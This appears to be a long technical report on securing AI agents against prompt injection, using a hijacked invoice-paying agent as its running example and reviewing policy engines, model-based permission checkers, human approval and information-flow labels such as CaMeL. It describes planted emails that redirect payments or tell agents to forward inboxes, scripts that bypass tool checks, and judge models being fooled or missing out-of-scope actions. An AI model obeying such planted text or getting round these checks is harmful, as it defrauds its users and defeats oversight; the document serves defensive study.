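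In a simulated attack, a hijacked agent requests access to one private repository per minute. It gets eight before its remaining budget is too small for another, and loses access to all eight when the budget runs out about ten minutes later. The system refuses both of its attempts to publish through a public repository. The owner sees one strange request for 22 more repositories instead of 22 separate prompts.

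Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the scheme and have not tried it on a real agent. They don't know whether models would respond to the prices, but the limits would hold either way.

The invoice agent's ordinary job breaks the Rule of Two, because the agent reads emails from outsiders, sees the company's financial records and makes payments. Parkinson and colleagues accept that some legitimate work needs all three properties. They would require the owner's approval for each such use, or a trusted process that passes cleaned-up data to a separate session. With the first option, Dana would have to approve every payment.

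### Permissions written from the user's request

Dana's request comes from a trusted person and arrives before the agent has opened any email, so a system can derive the agent's permissions from the request before an attacker can influence them. Two systems from 2025 developed this idea.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a prototype from Google in which a separate language model writes a policy for each task. The model receives the user's request, the tool documentation, and any context the developer has marked as trusted, such as file names and colleagues' addresses, but never the text of emails. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy might forbid deleting anything and allow the agent to send mail only from the user's account, only to work addresses, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. Ordinary code then checks each action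 against the policy, which stays the same for the whole task.

They tested Conseca on 20 office tasks with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, running each task five times:

| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed, allows everything except deletion | 12.2 |
| Fixed, forbids every change | 0.0 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |

They also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mailbox. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The demonstration used a single attack, so it gives no attack success rate.

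The main weakness of fixing the policy early is that the policy writer may have to guess what to allow. For example, the user might ask the agent to do what an email says, when the policy writer can't read that email. Conseca also checks actions one at a time, so it would let the agent send a large number of emails if each one was allowed individually.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the policy change during the task. A language model writes the first version from the user's request and the list of tools. Each rule names a tool and can restrict its arguments, for example to one recipient, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. As results come in, the model can propose a new policy. A solver, which is software that settles questions in formal logic, then compares the calls each version allows:

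A(new policy) ⊆ A(old policy)

If the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the change is an expansion and requires approval.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list contained in an email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model that writes the policies proposes to allow reading mail and posting messages, and someone has to approve this. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack account, the policy narrows to allow messages only to that recipient, which needs no approval. The agent then reads a planted email with an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if this instruction misleads the policy-writing model, allowing the agent to send email would expand the policy, so it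 would need approval, which the approver can refuse.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the simulated workplaces that CAISI used in its hijacking tests, and on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten other scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the policies:

| Test | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, first policy only, with no updates | 39.9% | 2.5% |
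| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Task completion stayed roughly the same on both benchmarks. Most of the protection on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which the model wrote before the agent had read anything. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 running the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

The main tests also approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the policies instead, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had little work.

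*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on a correct and complete policy, and that hostile text in a tool's result may lead the update step to loosen the rules. The solver detects any loosening but cannot determine whether it is justified, so the approver has to decide.

Dana's case shows a different weakness. The request to pay the week's invoices contains no account numbers, so the first policy might allow payments to any account. After reading the attacker's email, the model could restrict payments for that supplier to the attacker's account. The solver would accept this as a narrowing, because the old policy already allowed payments to that account. Shi and colleagues treat attacks that stay within the task's own privileges as outside Progent's scope, and left two such attacks out of their AgentDojo tests.

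Conseca could do better here if the developer treated the company's supplier database as trusted context. The policy, written before the agent opened the mailbox, could then list the account numbers on file, and a payment to the new account would fail. A payment to a supplier that really had changed banks would also fail until a person confirmed the change.

### Tests by other researchers

If the model ignores the text an attacker has planted, an attack test can't show whether the policy would have blocked the harmful call. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Ajar* by presenting calls directly to the defence. For each of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, they generated calls the task needs and calls it doesn't need, 10,471 tests in all, and recorded which ones each defence would allow.

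The five defences tested included Progent but not Conseca. AC4A, a newer system, has a model write a policy once per task from the request and the tool descriptions. Permission Assistant writes no policy and instead has a model judge each call against the request. Claude Code's Auto mode also has a model judge each call. CaMeL restricts calls based on where their data came from.

Anthropic's Sonnet 5 made the policy decisions in these results. The excess score is the share of unneeded calls that the defence allowed, weighted by harm, so that an irreversible transfer of money counts 27 times as much as a harmless read. A defence "admits" an attack if it would allow every call the attack needs.

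| Defence | Excess score | Attacks admitted | Tasks completed without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 0.10 | 34 of 609 | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| Permission Assistant | 0.08 | 25 of 609 | 85.6%, 74.2% |
| AC4A | 0.11 | 46 of 609 | 85.6%, 50.5% |
| CaMeL | 0.09 | 16 of 609 | 86.6%, 64.9% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 0.30 | 74 of 581 | 92.4%, 89.0% |

The test supports the claim that Progent reduces task completion only slightly, at least when a strong model writes the policy. When the smaller Haiku 4.5 wrote it, completion fell to 82.5%. The 34 admitted attacks, nearly 6%, are consistent with the 1.0% success rate that Shi and colleagues measured, because an admitted attack succeeds only if it also fools the agent. But they show that the low success rate depended partly on the agent's own resistance.

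Sharma and colleagues also scored two policies built from the benchmark's answer key, which no real system would have. The first allowed only the right tools for each task but did not limit their arguments. It had an excess score of 0.36 and admitted 99 attacks. The second also fixed the arguments, and it scored 0.002 and admitted one attack. Restricting only which tools an agent can call therefore leaves much of the danger in place.

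One of the tasks resembles Dana's. A user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the monthly rent payment, which should rise from 1,100 to 1,200. Progent allowed the change to 1,200, but it would also have allowed 12,000, zero or 0.01. Permission Assistant allowed only the correct amount, and CaMeL refused all four.

Progent's updates removed rights the task didn't need, so the excess score rose from 0.10 to 0.16 when Sharma and colleagues froze the first policy. But the updates also made Progent inconsistent, since it allowed 16 legitimate calls at one stage of a task and refused them at another.

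The table doesn't support a ranking of the first four defences because their margins of error overlap, but Auto mode is clearly looser. AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of the labels that mark a call as needed or unneeded. The other labels are based on rules that Sharma and colleagues wrote.

### Least agency

Permissions define what an agent can do, but they may not specify whether it needs approval first. Suppose two agents can submit payments of up to 10,000 euros, and one of them must wait for a person to confirm each payment. They have the same privileges, in the usual sense of operations and limits, but the agent that doesn't need confirmation has more agency.

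OWASP's "least agency", promoted in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, is meant to capture this difference. Howard summarises the idea in *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* as limiting what an agent can do once it has access and setting how closely a human watches it.

Howard sees least agency as an extension of least privilege that grows out of privileged identity management and privileged access management, two sets of controls companies already use for system administrators' work. Because an agent sometimes does an ordinary employee's work and sometimes an administrator's, Howard thinks it makes sense to combine these controls into something more capable, and suggests that least agency might be the leading candidate.

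Logically, Howard seems right. "May pay after Dana confirms" and "may pay" are different rights, and a company that grants the second when the first would do has granted too much. The separate term is still useful because many permission systems can't record the difference and use the same scope, "payments:submit", in both cases.

### Graduated autonomy

If a company doesn't know how much agency an agent can handle, it can start low and increase it. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) turns this into a procedure with four levels, named after job titles. ("Principal" here means a senior employee, not a party with access rights.)

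| Level | What the agent may do | Dana's agent at this level | Minimum time before promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read and report | Flags invoices that don't match an order | 2 weeks |
| Junior | Act only after a human approves | Prepares payments for Dana | 4 weeks |
| Senior | Act within limits, then notify someone | Pays, then tells Dana | 8 weeks |
| Principal | Act alone within its domain and pass on unusual cases | Pays, and asks Dana only about odd invoices | No further level |

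Besides time, a Junior agent needs accuracy above 95% to become Senior, and a Senior agent needs more than 99% to become Principal. Every promotion also requires a security check, evidence of business value, a record free of critical incidents, and approval from the people responsible. A significant incident automatically demotes a Principal agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend increasing autonomy in steps and reducing it after failures.

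The thresholds are weaker than they look. The framework measures a Junior agent's success partly by how often people accept its recommendations. If users approve 93% of prompts anyway, an acceptance rate of 95% may reflect the users more than the agent. If Dana's agent makes 20 payments a week, it makes only 160 in eight weeks, and a perfect record over that many payments is still compatible with an error rate of almost 2%.

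A clean record is even weaker evidence that the agent can resist attacks, because perhaps nobody attacked it in those weeks. The framework requires adversarial testing only for promotion to Principal. A Senior agent could therefore pay invoices without Dana's approval before anyone had tested it with a false change of bank details. It would make more sense to run that test before the agent's first unsupervised payment.

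The Cloud Security Alliance cites one case as evidence, in which an unnamed healthcare IT team started its agent as an Intern and then promoted it to Junior. People approved more than 95% of the agent's recommendations unchanged. The account ends before the agent acted without approval, so it provides no evidence about the riskier half of the framework.

### The subscription renewal

In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent tries to renew a lapsing document-signing subscription. The tool, vendor and amount are all within its permissions, but nobody has authorised a new contract. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to the task and requiring separate approval for any new commitment.

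A fixed role or a narrow scope for payments would allow the renewal. A time-limited grant would help only if the agent had to request a new one for the renewal, which it wouldn't if it already had one for payments.

When permissions are derived from the request, the outcome depends on how the policy is worded. "Pay approved vendors up to the limit" allows the renewal, but "Pay only the invoices that were open on Friday morning" blocks it unless the vendor has already sent an invoice for next year. Under Progent, the agent's need for the subscription might also prompt a request to expand the policy. That request would be honest and sound reasonable, so a busy approver could easily accept it.

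Under the Agentic Trust Framework, a Junior agent would have to ask before renewing. A Senior agent with authority over payments might renew first and notify Dana after the company was already committed to the contract.

A permission list can express the missing limit only if it can check the details that the limit depends on. Suppose the agent makes two payments of 600 euros to the same vendor, one for last year's subscription and one to start the next. If the calls contain the same vendor, amount and account number, a list that checks only the tool and its arguments must allow both or block both, although the company wants only one. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about lists of tool names, which can't separate a correct rent change from a malicious one.

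The company can solve this by requiring every payment to include the number of an order that a person has already approved. It could also split the payment tool into one for settling existing orders and one for making new commitments, and give the agent only the first. A permission list could then express the limit exactly, but only because someone had foreseen the problem and changed the payment system.

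The same approach is harder to apply to email. If the vendor asks whether the company wants to renew, the agent might answer "Yes, please go ahead", which could be enough to commit the company. Sending that reply would use the same operation, and perhaps the same address, as asking for a missing invoice. Only the meaning differs, and a fixed list of permissions can't be used to check that reliably. The company could restrict the agent to a few standard messages, such as a request for an order number, and leave Dana to write every other reply.

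## Authorising each tool call

A permission list only has an effect if some component checks an agent's calls against it. In per-request authorisation, a policy enforcement point holds each tool call until a policy decision point allows or denies it. The check has to happen before the call runs because a payment or a sent email can be hard to undo.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose Dana's agent proposes to pay a supplier's invoice for 8,400 euros. The check goes like this:

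1. The enforcement point intercepts the call before it reaches the payment system.
2. It converts the call into a standard request. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, use four headings that are common in policy software: principal (who is acting), action, resource (what the action affects) and context (everything else that matters).
3. It adds facts from the company's own systems, such as Dana's payment limit.
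4. The decision point finds the rules that match the request and works out a single answer.
5. The enforcement point runs the call, refuses it, or holds it until a person decides. It also logs the decision.

The request for this payment might contain the following:

| Attribute | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| User | Dana, with a limit of 10,000 euros | Access token and staff database |
| Agent | invoice-agent | The agent's certificate |
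| Task | Pay the invoices open on Friday morning | Record created when Dana gave the instruction |
| Tool | Submit payment | Tool call |
| Arguments | Supplier, invoice number, 8,400 euros | Tool call |
| Destination | Account ending 4471 | Tool call |
| Stored facts | The invoice is unpaid, and the confirmed account ends 0832 | Finance database |

The model writes the tool name, the arguments and the destination, so an attacker who has hijacked the agent can choose them. The other attributes must come from somewhere the model can't influence. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent able to state its own identity could escape the rules written for it.

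Several rules may match one request, so the decision point needs an order of precedence. In UPA, a rule that denies the call overrides one that requires approval, which overrides one that allows it. If no rule matches, the call is denied. Millstone and colleagues also refuse the call if the policy fails to load or the check itself produces an error.

Millstone and colleagues have the harness return only a general failure message to the model after a refusal, or "pending" if the call is waiting for a decision. It never returns the rule or the reason. A detailed explanation could help a hijacked agent get around the rule, but it could also help an agent that mistyped an invoice number correct the mistake. OpenAI wants the people who operate an agent to know which control blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception, since unexplained refusals push users towards less controlled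 tools. A company can inform its operators without helping a hijacked agent by sending the explanation to Dana and keeping it out of the model's context.

### A short policy and two calls

Companies often write such rules in a language designed for the purpose. Cedar, from Amazon, and Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent project, are two of the best known. A Cedar-style policy for Dana's agent might look like this:

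```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"submitPayment",
  resource is Supplier
)
when {
  context.invoiceInTask &&
  context.amount <= context.userLimit
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"submitPayment",
  resource is Supplier
)
unless {
  context.account == resource.confirmedAccount
};
```

The first rule lets the invoice agent pay a supplier if the invoice belongs to the task and the amount is within the user's limit. The second forbids anyone from sending a supplier's payment to an account other than the one a person has confirmed. Cedar refuses any request that no "permit" rule matches, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit".

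| Call | First rule | Second rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 8,400 euros to the confirmed account | Permits | Does not apply | Allowed |
| Pay 8,400 euros to the account in the attacker's email | Permits | Forbids | Refused |

The second result depends on who can change the confirmed account number. A hijacked agent with permission to edit the number can replace it and then make a payment that passes both rules, so the company has to keep the number where the agent can't write to it. *ToolFence* (2026) offers another approach, in which a plan written before the agent reads any untrusted text can require an argument to come from a particular field in a particular tool's result. With such a plan, Dana's company could require the account number to come from the finance database.

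This policy would still allow twenty payments of 9,000 euros for twenty genuine invoices. Cedar evaluates each request separately and does not store earlier ones. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that this limits its use for work that depends on the order of actions. Another component could keep a running total and supply it as context, but it would have to handle payments one at a time, because two simultaneous calls might both read the old total and both pass. Millstone and colleagues designed a rule for cumulative limits but did not include it in the software they released. *Trident* (2026) puts the order of actions in the policy itself, as a set of states with permitted tool calls leading from one to the next.

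### Where to put the check

A company can enforce its policy in the harness, in a gateway between the agents and their tools, or in the system that the call affects.

| Place | Information available there | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The user's instruction, the conversation so far and each call the model proposes | Calls from other programs, and whatever a script does once it is running |
| Gateway | Each call and the full response, for all agents that connect through it | Connections that bypass it, and the purpose of a call unless the harness passes it on |
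| Affected system | Its current records and every request it receives, from agents, people or scripts | The conversation, the task, and what the agent did elsewhere |

*Agentao* (2026) describes a harness with built-in enforcement. It evaluates each tool call based on the arguments, the session state and the active policy, then allows the call, asks the user or refuses. Fixed safety checks run first, so a user's approval of a broad class of actions can't accidentally override them. These checks are of little use if someone modifies the harness, which is a realistic risk when it runs on an employee's laptop.

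A gateway is harder to tamper with from the laptop. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, it can also remove records or fields from a tool's response before the agent receives it. The data owner sets the maximum permissions for any agent, and an agent's developer can only narrow them.

Tests of the design used four models on 71 tasks, with simulated copies of the business systems Jira and ServiceNow. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the agent, if an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. With only data-handling rules in the agents' prompts, 57.6% of trials failed; adding the gateway reduced this to 0.2%.

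The gateway also reduced the share of requests that agents fulfilled, from 79.1% to 60.9%. But many of the requests fulfilled without the gateway had involved a leak or a forbidden action, and the share fulfilled with neither rose by about 22 percentage points when the gateway was used. In four final answers, an agent worked out an exact protected value that the gateway had never let through.

These results mainly concern reading data. The tests did not cover the full controls on writing data or the human approval process, so they are only indirect evidence about payments. Millstone and colleagues work for Redpanda, which has a production version of the system.

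A gateway can reliably remove a field from a tool's output only if it has a description of the output's structure. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on popular open-source MCP servers, of which only 234 declared this structure. For the rest, somebody has to write and maintain the description.

OpenAI advises putting each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, which for Dana means in the payment system. A rule about confirmed accounts would then also apply to payments made by a script or with a stolen token. But the payment system can't determine whether an invoice belongs to Dana's task unless the harness or the authorisation server provides that information in a form it can trust. The company will probably need checks in more than one place.

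### Why a command shell weakens these checks

Rules like the Cedar policy rely on a tool's name describing its effect. That works for "submit payment", which does one thing, but not for a command shell, which runs any command the agent writes and so can do almost anything the underlying computer can.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website, then copies a confidential inventory into the same file and runs exactly the same upload command again. Only the first upload is safe, but a rule that judges each command on its own must allow both or refuse both.

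Reading a command closely doesn't always show what it will do, because a command that starts a Python script may open files and network connections that do not appear in the command itself. Running the script to find out may cause the harm that the check should prevent, unless a sandbox contains the effects.

If Dana's agent had a shell and was hijacked, it could write a script that contacted the payment system directly. The harness would record a call to "run command" and would not apply the rule about payments. A check at the payment system would still work, and the script would need a valid token. The invoice agent has no obvious need for a shell, so the easiest solution is not to give it one, though coding agents can rarely work without one.

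### Decisions that go stale

Developers sometimes save time by reusing stored authorisation decisions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker can exploit an outdated approval if the system checks permissions only at start-up. In their guidance's example, a customer support agent keeps relying on cached decisions after an attacker has compromised its scheduling component.

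At start-up, the system could decide only whether the agent was allowed to use the account-management functions, because it had no information yet about which customer, support ticket or component a particular call would involve. A check at the time of the call can use these details, so it could refuse an attempt by a scheduling component to change an account.

Repeating the original check before every call would have achieved much less, because the organisation had granted the component broad access and every call would have passed. A fresh decision helps only if it considers new information, such as the details of the call or a change since the last decision.

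Paying an invoice changes what the agent is authorised to do. If it pays the invoice at 14:10, it must not pay it again at 14:11, but a stored approval from the first payment would allow the second.

Speed is not a strong reason to store decisions when software is applying fixed rules. Raghav and colleagues measured how long their engine took, with the matching rule placed last so that it had to search the whole list:

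| Number of rules | Median time | Time within which 95% of decisions finished |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 ms | 0.08 ms |
| 1,000 | 3.1 ms | 4.4 ms |
| 5,000 | 17.2 ms | 108 ms |

These times exclude network delay. Extra checks can also take far longer than evaluating the rules. For example, a tool that finds and removes personal data added about 2.4 seconds on average.

### The gap between check and use

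Even an authorisation decision made for a single call can be out of date by the time the call takes effect. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability, in which someone changes what a program has checked before the program acts on the result.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied the problem in agents that read something in one call and act on it in a later one. They found a possible vulnerability of this kind in 56 of 66 multi-step tasks from the AgentDojo simulations, counting openings that an attacker might use, not successful attacks. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), later research found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its click.

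Lilienthal and Hong measured an average gap of 1.7 seconds between the two calls in a simulated chat workspace. The model spent most of that time processing the first result. Merging the two calls into one operation cut the gap to 0.07 seconds. Their other defences were less effective. Rewriting the user's prompt reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, and an automatic detector found at most a quarter of the vulnerable sequences.

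Suppose Dana's agent confirms a supplier's account number, then submits a payment that names only the supplier. If someone changes the record in the 1.7 seconds between the two steps, the money goes to the new account. The company can prevent this by requiring the payment call to include the account number. The payment system then compares it with the confirmed number and commits the payment in a single database transaction, during which nobody can change the record. A gateway can't guarantee this, because the record may change after the gateway lets the call through.

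### What fixed rules can decide

Fixed rules give the same answer to the same request every time, so a company can test them before relying on them. Millstone and colleagues mention an analysis tool for Cedar that can find rules that conflict or never take effect, but the tool can't check whether the rules match what the company wants.

UPA's engine gave the right answer in all nine basic tests, which covered mismatched requests and conflicting rules. In one example, a policy requires the finance director's approval for purchases above 1,000,000, and the engine holds an order for 1,500,000 until the director decides.

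On a larger set of 1,400 scenarios from seven sectors, including banking and healthcare, UPA was right 94.1% of the time, so a predictable system can still be wrong in about one case in seventeen. Some errors may come from the step before the rules apply, when a language model translates a request in ordinary English into an action and a resource. If the model chooses the wrong action, the engine will apply its rules to the wrong request. Raghav and colleagues, who work for UPA's developer, SuperAgentX, report only one test of this step. An ordinary tool call already has a name and arguments, so software can usually convert it into an action and a resource without a model.

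A bigger limitation is that many sensible rules are hard to write in a form that software can enforce. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers wrote in instruction files for Claude Code. An automated classifier estimated that the product's permission settings could enforce 16.6% of them, but labels from human annotators suggested the true share was well below that. For example, a rule against committing secrets to a repository depends on what a file contains, while a permission setting typically matches a command, path or web domain.

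### Letting a model decide

A language model can check a call against its purpose. It might flag a subscription renewal as outside the task of paying this week's invoices, even if nobody had written a rule about renewals.

Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, took this idea a long way by building the policy decision point out of language-model agents. (Their system is unrelated to Khan and Syed's similarly named Agent-ZTA.) One agent receives each request and consults specialists in identity, certificates and threats, any of which can refuse it outright. If none does, other agents assess matters such as the state of the device. Each agent gives a trust score *s* and its own confidence in that score, *c*, both between 0 and 1. The system combines them into a weighted average:

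T = (sum of c × s) / (sum of c)

It allows the request if T reaches the threshold for that part of the network, for example 0.85 for a classified area. Low confidence alone does not reduce T. In the worked example, two of the four agents are only 70% confident, but all four give a trust score of 1, so T is 1.

They tested the system on 160 invented requests in a simulated military network. Half were legitimate, and the rest had faults such as a failed login check, an out-of-date device or a duplicate session. All the agents used the same model, Llama 3.1. Agentic-ZTA was right 95% of the time, wrongly allowing three requests and wrongly refusing five. (The published breakdown contains 78 requests that should have failed and 82 that should have passed, instead of 80 of each, so the figures may be slightly off.)

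Roy and colleagues also wrote the same policies as if-then rules. The rules got all 160 requests right and took 0.7 milliseconds on a request that took the agents 46 seconds. The agents took 134 seconds on another request, which passed the first two specialists and went on to two more agents. The tests ran without a graphics processor, which would probably make the agents much faster.

Roy and colleagues argue that models can handle new threats and adapt faster to new policies. Their test could not show this, because the rules already covered every fault in it. It also included no prompt injection. The comparison is a good reason to use ordinary rules to check facts, such as whether a certificate has expired, but it provides no evidence about judging the purpose of a tool call.

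*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) is more relevant to that question. It tested the model-based checkers in three coding agents on actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The researchers then repeated the test with an explicit statement of what the user had authorised:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed | Missed with the statement | Authorised actions wrongly blocked | Wrongly blocked with the statement |
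|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a stronger model from the same company did not help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code missed fewer out-of-scope actions with the stronger model, but only because the model refused to give a verdict and Claude Code blocks actions that have no verdict. It also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions, up from 23. The checkers seem to have failed more because they lacked a clear account of the task than because they could not apply one. The samples were small, though, with only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code.

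An attacker can also try to mislead the judge. Sistla and colleagues note that models reviewing commands remain vulnerable to prompt injection. If the judge reads the email about the supplier's new bank account, it may accept the email as a good reason for the payment. If the developer withholds the email, the judge may be harder to fool but will have less information.

According to OpenAI's guide, a fixed rule can enforce a payment limit or block an unapproved destination, while a review model can flag an ambiguous case and recommend that a person look at it. OpenAI says advisory checks should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically.

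The safest way to combine rules and a model is to let the model restrict what the rules allow but never extend it. For Dana's agent, the rules would check the account, the amount and the invoice. A model would then consider whether the payment fits the task, and could refer a subscription renewal to Dana. If an attacker fooled the model, the payment would still have to go to a confirmed account.

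### When a person decides

A decision point can allow a tool call, refuse it, or require human approval. Human approval suits calls that the company can neither always allow nor always refuse. It works only if the approver has the right information and pays attention.

OpenAI recommends showing the approver the proposed effect, the resource it affects and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. A useful prompt would show Dana the supplier, the amount and the account number, with a warning that the account number differs from the one used last month, rather than just "Invoice-agent wants to use the payment system". The enforcement point should take these details from the call itself, because a hijacked agent could write a misleading summary.

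Waiting for approval can extend the time between checking a call and running it from seconds to hours. Millstone and colleagues therefore want each approval to apply only to the exact call that the system is holding, so that the agent can't later change details such as the amount or reuse the approval. If nobody answers in time, the request is refused. The decision must also reach the gateway through a channel where the agent can't read or forge it.

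A company can also limit the damage from a bad approval. In *Trident*, a person can approve a call that exceeds the limits of the current task, but not one that violates the administrator's overall policy. In its example, that policy limits payments to $5,000 and to vendors already on file, so a tired or deceived employee could not approve a larger payment or a payment to a new vendor.

The best evidence on whether approvers pay attention comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the habit of clicking through frequent prompts "approval fatigue". By August 2026, users were accepting 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

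That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the prompts were probably for harmless commands. Hyrax, summarising Anthropic's data, reports a more telling test in which human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline during the session.

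Anthropic has largely replaced the prompts with this classifier, in a setting called auto mode. In August it became the default on most subscription plans. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions that run without a user present still start in manual mode, as do those configured for US health-privacy rules. If the classifier keeps blocking the agent's actions, the user eventually gets a prompt. Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warns that the feature may allow risky actions when the user's intent is unclear, and recommends running it in an isolated environment.

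The classifier's 89% and the finding that Claude Code's checker missed 67% of out-of-scope actions come from tests that measured different things. A command that deletes a disk looks dangerous whatever the task is, but an out-of-scope action may look ordinary, and the checker can recognise it only by comparing it with what the user asked for. The payment to the attacker also looks ordinary, so the 89% is a poor guide to how often a model would stop it.

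People seem to review some decisions more carefully than others. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Users evidently read the plans, though they may reject many of them because they want the work done differently, not because they have spotted a danger.

Dana's company could apply this by replacing twenty prompts with one list on Friday afternoon. The payment system would put any supplier with a new account number at the top and hold that payment separately. Dana still couldn't tell from the screen whether the new number was genuine, so approval would have to require a record that someone had phoned the supplier, rather than a click.

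## Limiting what a misled agent can do: data flow and isolation

Zero trust assumes that an attacker has already got in. The equivalent for an agent is to assume that some text has already misled the model, and to ask how much harm it can still do. OpenAI uses the term "effective blast radius" for the harm that remains possible after all enforced controls have worked. In its example, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies that a person must approve. Approval limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read sensitive records by then, and they may leak through another route that needs no approval.

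Information-flow control reduces the damage a misled agent can do by labelling data and restricting what it may influence or where it may be sent. Isolation limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. Both can work even if the model fails to detect the attack.

### Labels for integrity and confidentiality

Dorothy Denning published the mathematics of information-flow control in 1976. An integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced a piece of data, which determines whether the data may influence an action. A confidentiality label records who may read the data, which determines where it may go.

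When a program combines data, the result gets the most restrictive combination of the labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write this operation as ⊔:

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

{Dana, auditor, supplier} ⊔ {Dana, auditor, lawyer} = {Dana, auditor}

The sets in the second line list permitted readers, and the result contains only those who appear in both. If an agent summarises a supplier's contract together with the lawyer's comments on it, only Dana and the auditor may receive the summary.

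An integrity label describes where data came from, not whether it is true, so an honest email from a supplier gets the same untrusted label as an attacker's email.

### The payment to the attacker, with labels

Suppose the agent proposes to pay the invoice for 8,400 euros to the account in the attacker's email. Dana's login, the agent's certificate, the tool and the amount all pass their checks, as before. The labels add this:

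| Part of the call | Source | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to make a payment | Dana's instruction | Trusted |
| Supplier | Company's purchase order | Trusted |
| Amount | Company's purchase order | Trusted |
| Account number | Email from outside the company | Untrusted |

If the policy requires every part of a payment to be trusted, the enforcement point refuses the call. A rule that compares the account number with a confirmed account would also stop it. Labels are more useful when the company has no correct value to compare against, for example when an email supplies a delivery address or a link.

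An attacker can get around the rule if the label is lost. For example, the agent might copy the new account number into the supplier's record, then read it back when it pays. In the design by Costa and colleagues, whatever a tool writes inherits the labels of the call and its arguments, so the number would stay labeled untrusted. An ordinary finance database has nowhere to store such a label, so Dana's company would have to block the change to the record as well.

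The rule can also be too strict. If the agent takes the amount from the supplier's PDF instead of the purchase order, the amount is untrusted too, and the agent can't pay anyone. The company therefore needs an approved way to turn untrusted data into trusted data, which security researchers call endorsement. Phoning the supplier on a number already on file would count. The equivalent for secrets is declassification, which lets people read data they previously couldn't.

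### CaMeL

CaMeL is a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on the "dual LLM" pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023 and which separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. Following the description by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, it would handle Dana's request like this:

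1. A planning model receives the request and the tool descriptions. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, before anything has opened the mailbox.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It makes the tool calls and stores the results in variables, without showing them to the planning model.
3. When the program needs a fact from a piece of text, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an account number.
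4. The interpreter records the sources and permitted readers of each value, and carries these labels over to anything computed from it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

The plan might look like this:

```
for invoice in list_open_invoices():
    mail = search_mailbox(invoice.supplier)
    account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", mail)
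    submit_payment(invoice.supplier, invoice.amount, account)
```

The attacker's email can't add a step to this program. If it contained an instruction to forward the mailbox, the quarantined model might try to comply, but it has no tool for sending mail. The email can still change the value of `account`, and only the label check in step 5 stops the program from paying the account the email supplies. Nikolaou and colleagues give a suitable rule, which forbids sending money if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source.

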